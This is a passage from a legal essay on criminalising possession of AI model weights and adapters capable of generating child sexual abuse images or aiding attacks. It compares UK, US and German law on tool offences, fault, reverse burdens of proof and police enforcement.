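Even so, a criminal court should not borrow the Munich definition of a copy. It suits a dispute about royalties, where the loser pays damages and changes its product. In a possession case, a court using it could convict someone of having an image that only a specialist with full access to the weights could recover. English courts already refuse to convict people of possessing deleted files they cannot recover. Lemley and Cooper predict that courts in copyright cases will ask whether extraction is straightforward, and that test would fit possession much better. A's ignorance would usually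 prevent a conviction too, since the Court of Appeal's test in *Okoro* requires a person to know that he has an image or group of images.

C's adapter is the most likely of the four files to contain illegal images. Training an adapter on a few dozen photographs of one child typically involves repeating them many times, which causes memorisation. If investigators could show that a simple request returned one of the original photographs, it would be reasonable to say that C has a copy of it. But they would need the original for comparison, and many adapters would fail the test because they produce new images of the child and no recognisable old ones, a difference that would matter little to a victim. The contents of weights are therefore a poor basis for a general rule, though they may occasionally support a charge under existing law.

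### Suitable for crime, or meant for it

Legislatures have written laws about criminal tools for decades, and most have avoided criminalizing a tool solely because it can be used to commit a crime. That test would cover radio receivers, which can pick up private conversations, and almost any computer, since it can be used to break into another one.

The 1968 federal ban on wiretapping devices, § 2512 of Title 18, is the closest American precedent for a possession offence of this kind, because it carries up to five years in prison and does not require an intention to eavesdrop. It applies if the possessor knows or has reason to know that the device's design "renders it primarily useful for the purpose of the surreptitious interception" of communications. The Senate committee behind the law had in mind devices such as a transmitter hidden in a martini olive and a microphone disguised as a wristwatch.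 A device could be illegal even if it had some innocent uses, but the committee wanted the category to be fairly narrow.

Courts have applied this to ordinary products that someone had altered. In the early 1990s, dealers were modifying satellite television decoders so that customers could watch channels without paying. The decoders were lawful when they left the factory, and even a modified one could still show channels the customer had paid for. In *United States v. Davis* (1992), the full Eighth Circuit overruled its own decision from the previous year and held that § 2512 covered the modified decoders. The court assessed the device as the dealer had modified it. By that reasoning, C could not defend an adapted model by pointing out that the original was legitimate.

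In the same field, the broadcaster DirecTV treated capability as proof. In the early 2000s it sued thousands of people who had bought devices for programming smart cards. Pirates used these devices to get free television, but the devices also had ordinary uses in computer security, and some buyers said they had never owned a satellite dish. In 2004, after negotiations with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, the company agreed to stop suing people merely for having general-purpose devices. These were civil claims, and many defendants had paid to settle rather than fight. A is in much the same position as those buyers, except that A would face prison.

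The law against tools for breaking copy protection, § 1201 of Title 17, combines three of the definitions, any one of which is enough. It covers a product if it was primarily designed to get round the protection, if it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that, or if the seller markets it for that use. It also covers parts of a product. In *321 Studios v. MGM* (2004), the maker of DVD-copying software argued that its programs had lawful uses, but a federal court in California found that the part that defeated the encryption did nothing else of commercial importance.

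This approach would easily cover C's adapter. But § 1201 applies to people who make, import or supply such tools, not to people who merely have them. That limit seems sound, because a seller knows how he advertises his product and Congress can fairly hold him responsible for it, while a buyer may have seen a different advertisement or none.

Marketing is a weak basis for a possession offence, though it can be very good evidence of design. In 2014 the seller of a phone-monitoring app pleaded guilty under § 2512. His business plan had predicted that most sales would come from people who suspected their partners of cheating, which made it hard to present the app as a tool for worried parents. An adapter's public description could be just as revealing. But two people can publish identical weights, one with a description that advertises a criminal use and the other with a bland description, and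 it would be absurd if only the first file were contraband. Offenders would also quickly learn to write bland descriptions.

Most countries' laws on hacking tools follow the Budapest Convention of 2001, an international treaty on cybercrime. Article 6 covers programs "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into computers. According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, but thought exclusive design would be almost impossible to prove. They also rejected covering every program and relying on the owner's intent alone. They compromised on an objective test for the program plus a requirement of intent, so a person commits the possession offence only if he means somebody to use the program for a crime. Countries may also choose not to criminalise possession of these programs.

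The treaty expressly exempts authorised testing of computer systems. In Germany, § 202c of the Criminal Code, added in 2007, punishes people who prepare certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing programs "whose purpose" is to commit them. Since a program has no purpose of its own, this wording raises the question of whose purpose counts. Despite the treaty's exemption, the head of a security company, a computer science lecturer and a private computer user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that they used such programs every day and might now be criminals.

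The court turned the complaints away in May 2009 because it read the section as putting none of the three at risk. It held that a program falls within the section only if somebody developed or modified it with the intention that people would use it for these crimes. Being suited to crime, even particularly well suited, is not enough. The intention must also show outwardly, for example in the form of the program itself or in advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. Ordinary security tools are dual-use and so fall outside the section. The company also tested its clients' systems with some real malicious software, which could fall within it, but the company was not guilty because it had its clients' permission and was not preparing a crime.

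The German decision on § 202c is the best judicial treatment of the problem, and its reasoning applies to weights almost unchanged. It would not cover A's model, and probably not D's, since the person who removed the safeguards may only have wanted answers without lectures. C's adapter does have the criminal purpose, but C would be guilty under § 202c only if C was also preparing an offence. The decision therefore supports the UK's definition of the object, but it also suggests that meeting the definition should not be enough for guilt.

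### A list of things instead of a definition

The British government has also tried to avoid defining criminal tools in general terms. The Home Office's *Possession offence draft impact assessment* (2022) describes police finding items such as hidden compartments in vehicles and strongly suspecting their use in serious crime, but being unable to prove it. The department proposed two alternatives.

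Under one option, Parliament would list particular articles and make it an offence to possess one with "reasonable grounds to suspect" that somebody would use it in serious crime. The department admitted that this could criminalise people who suspected nothing, but argued that the listed articles were so closely associated with crime that their owners should be alert. Under the other option, the offence would cover any article, including computer programs, but only if the possessor intended a criminal use, or actually suspected one and had evidence for the suspicion.

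The narrower the class of objects, the less the prosecution would have to prove about the person. That trade is sensible only if the objects on the list are actually suspicious. The suggested list included encrypted phones as well as pill presses, hidden compartments and files for 3D-printed guns. The Home Office itself warned that a list with such a low threshold might deter people from lawfully buying or selling the articles.

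The Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 makes it an offence to possess any article on a short list chosen by Parliament, in circumstances that give rise to a reasonable suspicion that someone will use it in a serious offence. A defendant has a defence if he shows that he did not intend or suspect this. The list covers files for 3D-printing gun parts, two kinds of machine for making pills and capsules, and hidden vehicle compartments. Parliament left out encrypted phones, presumably because too many honest people have them.

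Model weights are not on the list, although ministers can add to it by regulations. Adding purpose-made models would be pointless now that the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers them. Adding models like D's would be a mistake unless the entry named particular models, because "AI model", unlike "vehicle concealment", covers an enormous class of useful things.

### How many lawful holders for each offender

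Defining illegal weights by what they can produce could criminalize far more innocent people than offenders. Suppose, using invented figures, that one million people have a general image model and one in 1,000 of them uses it to make CSA images. A capability test would make all one million criminals, including 999,000 who have done nothing wrong, which is 999 innocent people for each offender. In general, if a fraction *p* of holders misuse a model, the test criminalizes (1 − *p*)/*p* innocent holders for each offender.

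Now suppose another 10,000 people have a purpose-made adapter, and nine in ten use it to make illegal images. A ban on the adapter would cover 9,000 offenders and 1,000 people who have made no illegal images. Finally, suppose 100,000 people have a model like B's, and one in 100 misuses it. The table shows the effect of widening the ban.

| What the law forbids (invented figures) | Offenders covered | Other people covered | Others per offender |
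|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-made adapters only | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Adapters and models like B's | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Every capable image model | 11,000 | 1,099,000 | 100 |

The middle row should worry people who draft these laws. A ban that looks well aimed can cover many people who aren't offenders if courts apply it loosely to models with a mixed or unclear purpose, because those models are far more common. Widening the ban from adapters to B's models adds 1,000 offenders and 99,000 other people.

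Nobody knows the real rates. The figure for adapters could be well below nine in ten if many people download them out of curiosity or in bulk. The 1,000 others would not all be blameless. Still, the rate for a general model would have to be implausibly high to change the conclusion. Even if one holder in 20 misused it, there would be 19 lawful holders for every offender.

For D, the ratio of lawful holders to attackers is far worse, but it is also less decisive because one attacker might kill thousands of people. With the earlier figure of one attacker per million holders, there would be 999,999 lawful holders for each attacker. Someone who thinks the danger is real can accept a licence requirement at that ratio much more easily than a flat ban.

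### Merged models, separate parts and changed purposes

A test based on design works well for C because somebody made the adapter for one purpose and C has an unmodified copy. It works less well for the many files that were made for several purposes or modified later.

Hobbyists often merge models. In the simplest method, a program averages the corresponding weights of two models with the same architecture. The new model has some of the abilities of both, and other people may merge it again. Suppose a hobbyist merges five popular models to get better landscapes, and one of them turns out to include an adapter made to produce illegal images, which an earlier user had mixed in. The hobbyist's model may be slightly better at producing such images as a result, which raises the question of whether it is contraband.

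The answer would be yes under a rule based on ancestry, both for this model and for every model descended from it. Such a rule could soon cover many people who had no way to learn their model's ancestry. The approach in *321 Studios*, examining the offending part, doesn't help either, because averaging leaves no separate part to examine. The lack of a separate part did not trouble the Munich judges in the case of song lyrics, but they had the lyrics as proof. With a merged model, the prosecution could show only that the model can produce illegal images, which is also true of A's model.

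It would be better to ask what the last person to change the model was trying to make, much as the court in *Davis* looked at the decoder as the dealer had left it. Under this test, someone who merges an adapter into a larger model to keep the adapter's ability to produce criminal images has made a CSA image-generator, and the hobbyist has not. An offender who learns what is in the hobbyist's model could still download it for that reason, and only an offence of possession with intent would cover him.

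An adapter raises the opposite problem, because it doesn't work without a base model, which is lawful. If C had deleted the base model, a strict capability test would not cover the adapter, although C could download another base model in minutes. American gun law sensibly treats a part designed solely to convert a rifle into a machine gun as a machine gun by itself, while the rifle remains an ordinary rifle. On the same principle, C's adapter is contraband even if C has no base model to use it with, and the base model stays lawful. If C permanently merges the two, though, the whole file becomes contraband.

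The law should be careful about treating a set of lawful files as contraband because of what somebody could make by combining them. In *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms* (1992), a company sold a pistol with a kit containing a shoulder stock and a long barrel. A buyer could assemble a lawful pistol or a lawful rifle, but could also attach the stock and keep the pistol's short barrel, which would make a weapon subject to a special federal tax. The Supreme Court held that the company had not made such a weapon just by selling the parts together, because the set had an obvious lawful use. Most collections of models and adapters on hobbyists' computers also have an obvious lawful use.

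Purposes can also change when a file changes hands. Someone might obtain B's model, which its maker intended for lawful adult images, because he has heard that it is good at illegal ones. Under a design test he is no more guilty than B. Conversely, an engineer might keep C's adapter to train a filter that blocks its output. The engineer needs a defence because the adapter was still made for a criminal purpose. American courts have taken the same strict view of suppliers. In *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2000), a case about a program for decrypting DVDs, the distributors said that its developers had only wanted to watch films on Linux computers. The judge thought this motive was immaterial because the program's function was to defeat the encryption.

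That distinction between motive and function has an odd consequence for section 46A. If a police laboratory fine-tunes a model to produce CSA images for testing detection software, and somebody steals a copy, the laboratory had a good motive and has a statutory defence. But the stolen copy is still a CSA image-generator in the hands of anyone who receives it, because the laboratory made the model to create CSA images. This seems the right result, and a test based only on whether the maker was a criminal would not produce it.

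## What the possessor must know

If the law defines an illegal model by the purpose somebody made it for, that settles which files are forbidden, but not what a possessor must know about them. Someone who downloads a folder of forty adapters may not know that one of them is like C's. Whether that person is guilty depends on the offence's fault element.

### Five levels of fault

The harshest option is strict liability, which requires no fault. If the prosecution proves that someone knew they had a file, and the file turns out to be illegal, that person is guilty. A slightly milder rule would convict only people who had cause to suspect what the file was, meaning that a sensible person with the same information would have suspected it, even if the defendant did not. A recklessness standard requires that the defendant saw the risk and unreasonably took it. Requiring knowledge is more demanding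 still, and the law could require knowledge of what the file can do or of what somebody made it for.

To compare these, suppose a legislature banned every model that can produce CSA images or seriously help with a weapon or a cyberattack, so all four possessors have a forbidden file. Suppose also that A and B follow the news, C chose the adapter from its description, and D knows the safeguards are gone. In the last row of the table, the ban covers only purpose-made models.

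| What the prosecution must prove | A: general image model | B: model fine-tuned on adult pornography | C: purpose-made adapter | D: language model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Cause to suspect what the file can do | Probably guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Recklessness about what it can do | Probably not guilty | Unclear | Guilty | Depends on why D keeps it |
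| Knowledge of what it can do | Guilty if well informed | Guilty if well informed | Guilty | Guilty if D has tested it or read about tests |
| Knowledge that somebody made it for crime | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless B knows the maker also wanted illegal images | Guilty | Not guilty |

Requiring knowledge usually protects innocent people, but requiring knowledge of what a file can do would protect A very little. The press has reported for years that people misuse general image models. A could become a criminal by reading one of those articles, while a neighbour who had the same model but didn't follow the news stayed innocent. A security researcher who had tested D's model thoroughly would fare worst under this rule. A recklessness standard would protect A better, because a jury could decide that keeping a common and useful program was a reasonable risk, but A could hardly argue this after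 becoming certain of what the model could do.

Knowledge of purpose does protect A, since nobody made A's model for crime. What the possessor has to know therefore matters more than how sure they have to be. (An offence that required further intent would acquit all four.)

### A parcel of tablets and a converted rifle

In November 1966, police stopped a van driven by Reginald Warner and found 20,000 amphetamine tablets in a box. He said he had collected two parcels from under the counter of a café and assumed that both contained scent, which he sold as a sideline. The trial judge told the jury that control of the box was enough to convict, and that Warner's ignorance could only reduce his sentence. The jury took three minutes to convict him, according to Lord Reid in *Warner v Metropolitan Police Commissioner; R v Warner* (1968), and he got two years in prison.

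*Warner v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968) badly divided the House of Lords. Four of the five judges held that the statute did not require a guilty mind. But three of the five also held that a man does not "possess" the contents of a parcel if he is completely mistaken about what they are. Lord Pearce distinguished a mistake about the kind of thing from a mistake about its qualities. A man who thinks his heroin tablets are aspirin still possesses heroin, but a man who thinks a parcel of tablets is a parcel of scent may not possess the tablets. The second man loses this excuse if he suspected something was wrong, or if he could have opened the parcel and did not. Lord Guest found the distinction metaphysical and feared that requiring knowledge would create "a drug pedlar's charter". Warner lost anyway, because the judges were sure that a properly directed jury would have convicted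 him.

Lord Pearce's distinction is hard to apply to weights, because a court could treat a model's abilities either as qualities or as something more like contents. If they are qualities, anyone who knows they have a model possesses it, whatever it can do. If they are more like contents, someone who thinks an adapter like C's draws landscapes has made as big a mistake as someone who confuses scent with tablets. His point about opening the parcel is more useful, because it makes blame depend on whether the possessor had a fair chance to look.

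English courts have been even stricter about guns. The defendant in *R v Howells* thought his revolver dated from 1860 or 1870, but it was a modern fake (e-lawresources' *R v Howells*). His belief was honest and reasonable (ICLR's *R v Howells*), but it was no defence. In *R v Hussain* (1981), the defendant had a metal tube with a spring-loaded pin that could fire a cartridge. He said he thought it was a toy, and he also lost. The Court of Appeal later applied the same rule to a man who had a package containing prohibited ammunition and said he believed the contents were innocent (LCCSA's *R v Nasir Zahid* (2010)). The UK Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal, according to *R v Gregory* (2011).

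The judges' main reason is that a defendant could too easily lie about not recognising the thing in his bag as a gun, and do so well enough to make a jury doubt his guilt. If Parliament banned models like D's without mentioning fault, the courts would start from the presumption in *Sweet v Parsley* that every offence requires a guilty mind. But they have held that Parliament displaced this presumption for guns, and a court frightened enough by D's model might decide the same about weights. Any such law should therefore state the fault element.

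In *Staples v. United States* (1994), federal agents had found a rifle in Harold Staples's home. Somebody had filed away a metal stop inside it and fitted several military parts so that it would fire continuously. Staples said it had never fired that way while he had it. The trial judge told the jury that it was enough for Staples to know he had a dangerous device of a kind the law was likely to regulate. The US Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the prosecution had to prove that he knew about the features that made the rifle a machine gun.

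The government had relied on an earlier case about hand grenades, in which the defendant could be convicted without knowing that they were unregistered. The justices replied that nobody is surprised to learn that having grenades is a crime, whereas about half of American homes had a gun, and most of those guns were lawful. They also thought the maximum sentence of ten years made it less likely that Congress had meant to punish ignorance.

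C's adapter is like the grenade, since nobody who knows what it is would be surprised that it is illegal. A's model is like an ordinary rifle. D's model is somewhere in between, and will probably become more like the rifle as more people use such models. But an American drafter should not assume that *Staples* would apply. Two years after the decision, *Department Memorandum* (Keeney, 1996) told federal prosecutors that the appeals courts disagreed about whether *Staples* covered every weapon in the same statute.

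The justices were confident that prosecutors could prove knowledge, partly because anyone who fires a machine gun finds out at once what it is. Using a model's weights is much less likely to reveal what they can produce. Someone could make birthday cards with an image model every week for years without seeing any sign that it could produce an illegal image.

### Why a file is harder to judge than a gun

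Even experts can fail to recognise an unfamiliar gun. In *Williams v R* (2012), a forensic scientist examining an imitation gun that fired blanks did not realise that anyone could easily convert it to fire live ammunition until he took it apart with an Allen key and a metal punch.

An ordinary user can't take a model apart in this way, because the file contains only numbers. The file's name and description may help, but whoever uploaded it may have lied or known very little about it. A drug is also easier to identify than a model, since a laboratory can test a tablet without anyone swallowing it.

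Running the model instead to see what it does may itself be a crime. If A asks an image model for a CSA image, A is guilty of making one if it appears, and perhaps of an attempt if it doesn't. It would be hard to justify blaming A for not investigating when the investigation is a crime. The UK has provided separately for authorised testing, but A is not an authorised tester. D may be able to test a language model legally, at least by asking it questions or using it to attack D's own computers. But D probably can't tell whether an answer about a pathogen is correct, and checking it in a laboratory would be dangerous and quite possibly illegal.

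A failed test also proves little, because somebody else may ask in a better way. In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues published a harmless example. They gave one of OpenAI's language models a set of arithmetic problems, and it got 17.7% of them right. When they added the words "Let's think step by step", it got 78.7%. OpenAI had already released the model, and the researchers did not change its weights, so the ability was already there.

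Nobody outside OpenAI had that model's file, but people make similar discoveries about models that anyone can download. If a law had forbidden possession of any model that scored above 50% on those problems, a downloaded model with the same results would have seemed lawful before the paper and unlawful after it, even though its owner hadn't changed the file. If the law required knowledge, the owner would at least be innocent until they heard about the discovery, whereas under strict liability they would be guilty before anyone knew the model had the ability.

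If a legislature decides to control models like D's, the fairest solution is to use the published list described earlier and require that D knew the model was on it, because D can't test for an ability that nobody has found yet. Undiscovered abilities matter less for C's adapter, because its maker fixed its purpose and later discoveries don't change it.

### The defences in section 46A

Under the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, what the possessor of a child sexual abuse image-generator knew is relevant only to two defences, which section 46A requires the defendant "to prove".

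Section 46A(2) protects a person who was sent the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. It applies even if the person knew what the file was. Someone who gets an adapter from a stranger in a group chat and deletes it that evening should be protected. The Act does not define an unreasonable time. What counts as unreasonable presumably depends on when the person noticed the file and how hard it was to remove.

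Section 46A(3) protects a person who "did not know, and did not have cause to suspect" that what they possessed was a CSA image-generator. The person must prove both parts. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court considered similar words in a terrorism case about parents accused of sending money to their son in Syria. It held that someone can have reasonable cause to suspect something without suspecting it, and courts will probably read section 46A(3) the same way. A careless person who never suspected anything could therefore face up to five years in prison.

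Parliament took this wording from the older law on possessing indecent photographs of children. It works better there because a person unsure about a photograph can look at it. With an adapter, a jury would have to decide what counts as cause to suspect when the only clues are a vague name and a few comments on a web page. The person with the folder of forty adapters can't use section 46A(2) for any of them if asking for the folder counts as asking for everything in it. Under section 46A(3), the outcome could depend on whether the file list included a suspicious name that the person never read.

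The two defences also leave a gap. Suppose B downloads a model that seems to be for lawful adult images, and a month later reads that its maker also designed it to produce illegal ones. B deletes it within the hour. Section 46A(2) never applied, because B had asked for the file, and section 46A(3) stopped applying once B knew what the model was. Read literally, the section makes B guilty of possessing the model during that hour, even though B did what the law should want. No sensible prosecutor would charge B, but people should not have to depend on a prosecutor's good sense.

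Parliament avoided this problem for companies. Under section 46B(6), an internet service that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was when the user provided it and removes it promptly on finding out. Having cause to suspect is not enough to make the company guilty. It is odd to treat a hosting company, which has lawyers and a moderation team, more leniently than an individual, and the simplest remedy would be to give both the same defence.

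### Who has to prove it

A defendant who bears a legal burden must persuade the jury that his account is more likely true than not. An evidential burden is lighter, because he has only to produce some evidence for his account, and the prosecution must then disprove it. Excuses under section 58 of the Terrorism Act carry an evidential burden. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 40% chance that C did not know what the adapter was and had no cause to suspect it. The jury must convict if the burden is legal, but acquit if it is evidential.

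The European Convention on Human Rights protects the presumption of innocence, but it does not forbid reverse burdens altogether. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), a man collected a locked trunk at a Paris airport and said he was expecting a parcel of food. The trunk contained ten kilograms of cannabis. French customs law presumed that anyone found with smuggled goods was responsible for them. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this because the French courts had considered his explanation and could have acquitted him. But it required states to keep such presumptions within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence.

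English judges have applied this principle case by case. The drugs defence goes back to *Warner*, in which Lord Pearce suggested that Parliament should make defendants prove their ignorance. Two weeks after the judgment, the Home Secretary, James Callaghan, told MPs that he was starting a full examination of the law on possessing drugs (Hansard's *Dangerous Drugs* (1968)). In 1971 Parliament enacted a defence for people who could prove that they neither suspected nor had reason to suspect that they had a controlled drug. Thirty years later, the House of Lords considered that defence in *R v Lambert*, the case of a man convicted of having cocaine in a bag who had said he did not know about the cocaine. The majority thought a legal burden was disproportionate for an offence that could carry life imprisonment, so courts should read the defence as imposing only an evidential burden (*Restraint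 on Interference with Burden of Proof*).

In *Sheldrake* (2004), the Lords decided two cases together and reached opposite results, as summarised in LCCSA's *Attorney-General's Reference No.4 of 2002* (2004). A person found drunk in charge of a car may have to prove that he was not likely to drive it. A person accused of belonging to a banned terrorist group only has to raise the defence that he took no part in its activities while it was banned. The maximum sentence was three months for being drunk in charge and ten years for membership, but the cases also differed in other ways.

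The five-year maximum in section 46A falls between those two, so *Lambert* and *Sheldrake* do not settle the matter. The closest precedent is *Williams*, the case about the imitation gun, because the defence there had almost the same wording as section 46A(3). To be acquitted, Orette Williams had to prove that he did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that the gun was easy to convert. The Court of Appeal upheld that legal burden, even though the maximum sentence was ten years and the prosecution's expert had at first suspected nothing.

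The court's main reason is also the best argument for section 46A. The defendant knows where he got the object, who gave it to him and what they told him, while the prosecution may have no way of finding out. The judges also thought it was not obviously unfair to ask someone with such an unusual object to explain himself. That point is stronger for C's adapter than for a gun that looks like a toy, since few people come across such an adapter by chance. After *Williams*, an English court would probably uphold section 46A(3) as Parliament wrote it.

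That does not make it a good rule. The reply depends on the defendant having the evidence and the prosecution lacking it, but in cases about weights the police normally have the computer. It may show what C searched for, which page the file came from, when C last loaded it and what C told friends about it. The defendant may be worse placed, because the web page with the innocent description may have disappeared. A computer does not record why someone kept a file, and careful offenders delete their records, so the prosecution will have difficulty in some cases. But an evidential burden would already force the defendant to give an account that the police could check.

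Leaving section 46A(2) as it is would be fair, because a defendant can usually show that a file arrived unrequested and when he deleted it. For section 46A(3), Parliament should have imposed only an evidential burden, as it did for the reasonable excuse defence under section 58 of the Terrorism Act, where the maximum sentence is three times as long.

### What German prosecutors would count as intent

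German law takes a different approach to people who suspect what will happen but are not certain. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examined when somebody who publishes a model would be guilty of helping a user make CSA images. Computer scientists wrote a basic scenario in which a user in Germany downloads a general image model and uses it to make realistic illegal images, then changed one fact at a time. Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed the scenarios separately before meeting to settle their differences.

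In Germany, this offence requires at least conditional intent, which means that a person sees that a crime may result and accepts it. Somebody who sees the same risk but seriously trusts that nothing will happen is only negligent, and negligence is not enough. Recklessness in English law depends instead on whether taking the risk was reasonable. A publisher who foolishly trusted every user to behave could therefore be reckless in England without having conditional intent in Germany.

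Several facts changed the experts' assessment of the publisher:

- If somebody else had modified the model, responsibility shifted mainly to the last person to do so.
- It made no difference whether the model was for pictures of furniture or of people. A stated purpose that included nudity helped to prove intent, and a purpose of making CSA images made it clear.
- Up-to-date safeguards made liability unlikely, while missing or outdated ones could show that the publisher had accepted the risk. For a downloadable model, what counts is how good the safeguards are when the user downloads it, which may be years after publication.
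- A ban on CSA images in the terms of use did not protect the publisher, and could even help to prove that he had foreseen the risk.
- Technical expertise made it harder for him to say that he had trusted users not to misuse the model.

The treatment of terms of use is perverse because it gives publishers a reason not to write down a sensible rule. Like an offence based on knowing what a model can do, it makes thoughtful people easier to convict. The conclusions are the opinions of four lawyers about one country, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no prosecution of a model provider. But they note that in 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German business a two-year suspended sentence because the internet provider's customers could reach child abuse images. A higher court later overturned the sentence.

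Conditional intent suits possession better than publishing, because a possessor only has to consider what one file is, while a publisher has to predict what thousands of strangers will do. Almost anyone who publishes a popular image model can foresee that somebody will misuse it. If C saw a suspicious description, realised that the adapter was probably made for CSA images and kept it anyway, C accepted that possibility and can fairly be convicted. The person who downloaded forty adapters without reading the list did not accept it, but could still go to prison under section 46A for having had cause to suspect. An offence requiring knowledge or conditional intent about the adapter's purpose would convict C and acquit the careless downloader.

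## Whether the offence could be enforced and would reduce harm

The police would have to find the model file to enforce the offence, however carefully Parliament words the fault element. Nothing alerts them to a model on a home computer, so they will usually learn about it only because its owner has done something else that came to their attention.

### How the police find out

The case of Steven Anderegg, an American software engineer, shows how this can happen. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) sets out the prosecution's account. In October 2023 a social media company noticed that a user had sent what looked like AI-made abuse images to a child's account, and reported him to the national centre that collects such tips. The user had also told the child in messages how he made the pictures. Investigators linked the user's account to Anderegg, got a warrant and searched his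 home. They say he had used a general image model and some added software on his laptop to make hundreds of images. Nobody was looking for the model, and the police would probably never have searched his home if he had not sent any pictures.

British police rely on similar tips. Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports* describes new rules requiring certain online services to report child abuse content to the agency. These rules should produce more tips about people who share images, but few about C, who downloaded an adapter and shared nothing.

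Police can also trace buyers through a supplier. In an operation that Europol announced in February 2025, investigators arrested a Danish man who sold access to AI-made abuse images, then identified 273 of his suspected customers in other countries. Sellers of adapters may leave a similar trail of payments and messages.

English police would normally need a warrant to search C's home. A magistrate can issue one under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 if there are reasonable grounds to believe that somebody has committed an offence serious enough for the Crown Court and that the premises hold important evidence of it. The new section 46A offence is serious enough. Until it comes into force, a record that C bought an adapter does not prove a crime by itself, so the police have to argue that C has probably made images with it. A magistrate might well accept that argument, but the new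 offence would make it unnecessary.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also gives border officers a new power to make a traveller unlock a phone or laptop, and to scan the device, if they reasonably suspect that the traveller is carrying digital abuse images. According to the Home Office's factsheet on the Act, the scan takes about 15 seconds and finds only files that match a police database of known abuse material. It would miss C's adapter unless the police had added it to the database. A traveller who refuses without reasonable cause faces arrest and a full forensic download, which could reveal the adapter.

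### What a fingerprint can identify

Scans like this one depend on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a file's contents. One common method has about 10⁷⁷ possible results. If the police compare a million files on a laptop with a million files on their list, there are 10¹² pairs, and the chance of even one accidental match is about 1 in 10⁶⁵. A match is therefore practically conclusive proof that the laptop holds an exact copy of a listed file, whatever the file's name.

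The same method cannot identify a file that is only similar to a listed one. By design, any change to a file, however small, gives it a completely different hash. If one weight in a model changes in its last decimal place, the model will produce the same pictures, but its hash will match nothing on the list. For photographs, investigators have a second kind of hash, which describes roughly how a picture looks and so still works after someone has resized it. They have no routine equivalent for weights. An expert can sometimes show that one model was made from another by comparing their weights, but needs a copy of the suspected original.

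A list of hashes would work well for a popular adapter that offenders pass around unchanged. It would not detect an adapter that someone trained at home on pictures of a neighbour's child, which may be the most urgent kind to find. Somebody also has to find each model and establish what it is before its hash can go on the list. A match shows only what the file is, so the prosecution would still need other evidence if it had to prove that the owner knew.

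### Proving what somebody made the file for

Without a match, an examiner has to work out the file's purpose, mostly from evidence around it.

| Evidence | What it shows about the maker's purpose | What it shows about the possessor |
|---|---|---|
| File name or seller's description | A lot if explicit, little if vague | Knowledge, if the possessor read it |
| Captions or picture names left inside the file | What the maker trained it on | Little, unless the possessor is the maker |
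| Training pictures and logs on the same computer | A lot | That the possessor probably made the model |
| Saved prompts | Little | What the possessor wanted from it |
| Saved images | What the model can produce | Usually a more serious crime than having the model |

Some of this evidence survives by accident, though often there is nothing to recover. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that analysts can sometimes recover captions or the names of training pictures from an adapter, and that a generated image sometimes contains a record of the model and adapter used to make it. Such a record could link a picture on a website to a file on C's computer.

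The police could also run the model, because section 46B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts alongside section 46A, gives a defence to people who investigate crime. Producing an illegal image would prove very little by itself, because A's general model might do the same if an examiner tried hard enough. Comparing the model's output with and without C's adapter would be more informative. If a neutral request produces an abusive picture only with the adapter, somebody very probably trained the adapter to have that effect. Defence lawyers should be able to have their own expert repeat the test, so that expert would need legal protection too.

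Some adapters will still be hard to classify. In December 2025, Internet Watch Foundation analysts counted 202 models on one dark web forum. Some reproduced the faces of known abuse victims, and others produced particular sexual acts. A jury would have little trouble classifying those. But the forum also had models of child actors and young sports stars. A model that only reproduces a famous child's face could have come from a fan, and the best evidence of its purpose may be that somebody offered it on that forum. If C got his or her copy elsewhere, a prosecutor would find it much harder to prove its purpose.

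Saved images would make the possession offence easy to prove, but they also tend to make it unnecessary because they can support the more serious charge of making the images. Section 46A matters most when the computer holds a purpose-made adapter but no images. The prosecution then has to rely on names, descriptions and expert tests.

### Hosts, sellers and seized devices

People who supply models are much easier to find than people who keep them, because a seller has to advertise and take payment. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* describes subscription services that offered customers a choice of models of children, some clearly based on known victims. One successful investigation of such a service could cut off many customers at once and identify some of them.

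In 2025, UK police were arresting roughly 1,000 people a month for online child sexual abuse offences, and they normally examine those people's devices. Looking for purpose-made models at the same time would add some work, but police would already have identified a suspect, carried out a search and seized the devices. Most section 46A charges will probably start with these examinations.

Legitimate hosting sites can remove a model from public view within minutes, and section 46B gives them a strong reason to act promptly. But the limited evidence suggests that removed models can soon reappear elsewhere. In May 2025 a large model-sharing site, under pressure from payment companies, banned models that imitate real people. The news site 404 Media reported that by July users had uploaded their copies of more than 5,000 of the banned models to another large host. Most of these models imitated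 adult celebrities, and a host would presumably act faster against models of abused children, but removal would still not delete the copies users had kept.

In August 2024, the company behind an early open-weight image model deleted it from its main download page, and other people soon put up copies. Language models are no easier to withdraw. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of one only to approved researchers, but within about two weeks someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices, but people kept sharing the files.

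A developer can't recall published weights, as a simple example shows. Suppose 1,000 people have a model, and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it in response to a new law. The chance that every copy disappears is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Anyone who still has the model can make unlimited identical copies at almost no cost.

Removing a model from mainstream sites can reduce harm even if copies remain elsewhere. Someone who searches idly and finds nothing may give up rather than look on a hidden forum, which takes some determination. Nobody seems to have measured how many people give up. But this is a reason to act against hosts and suppliers whether or not possession is a crime.

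### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

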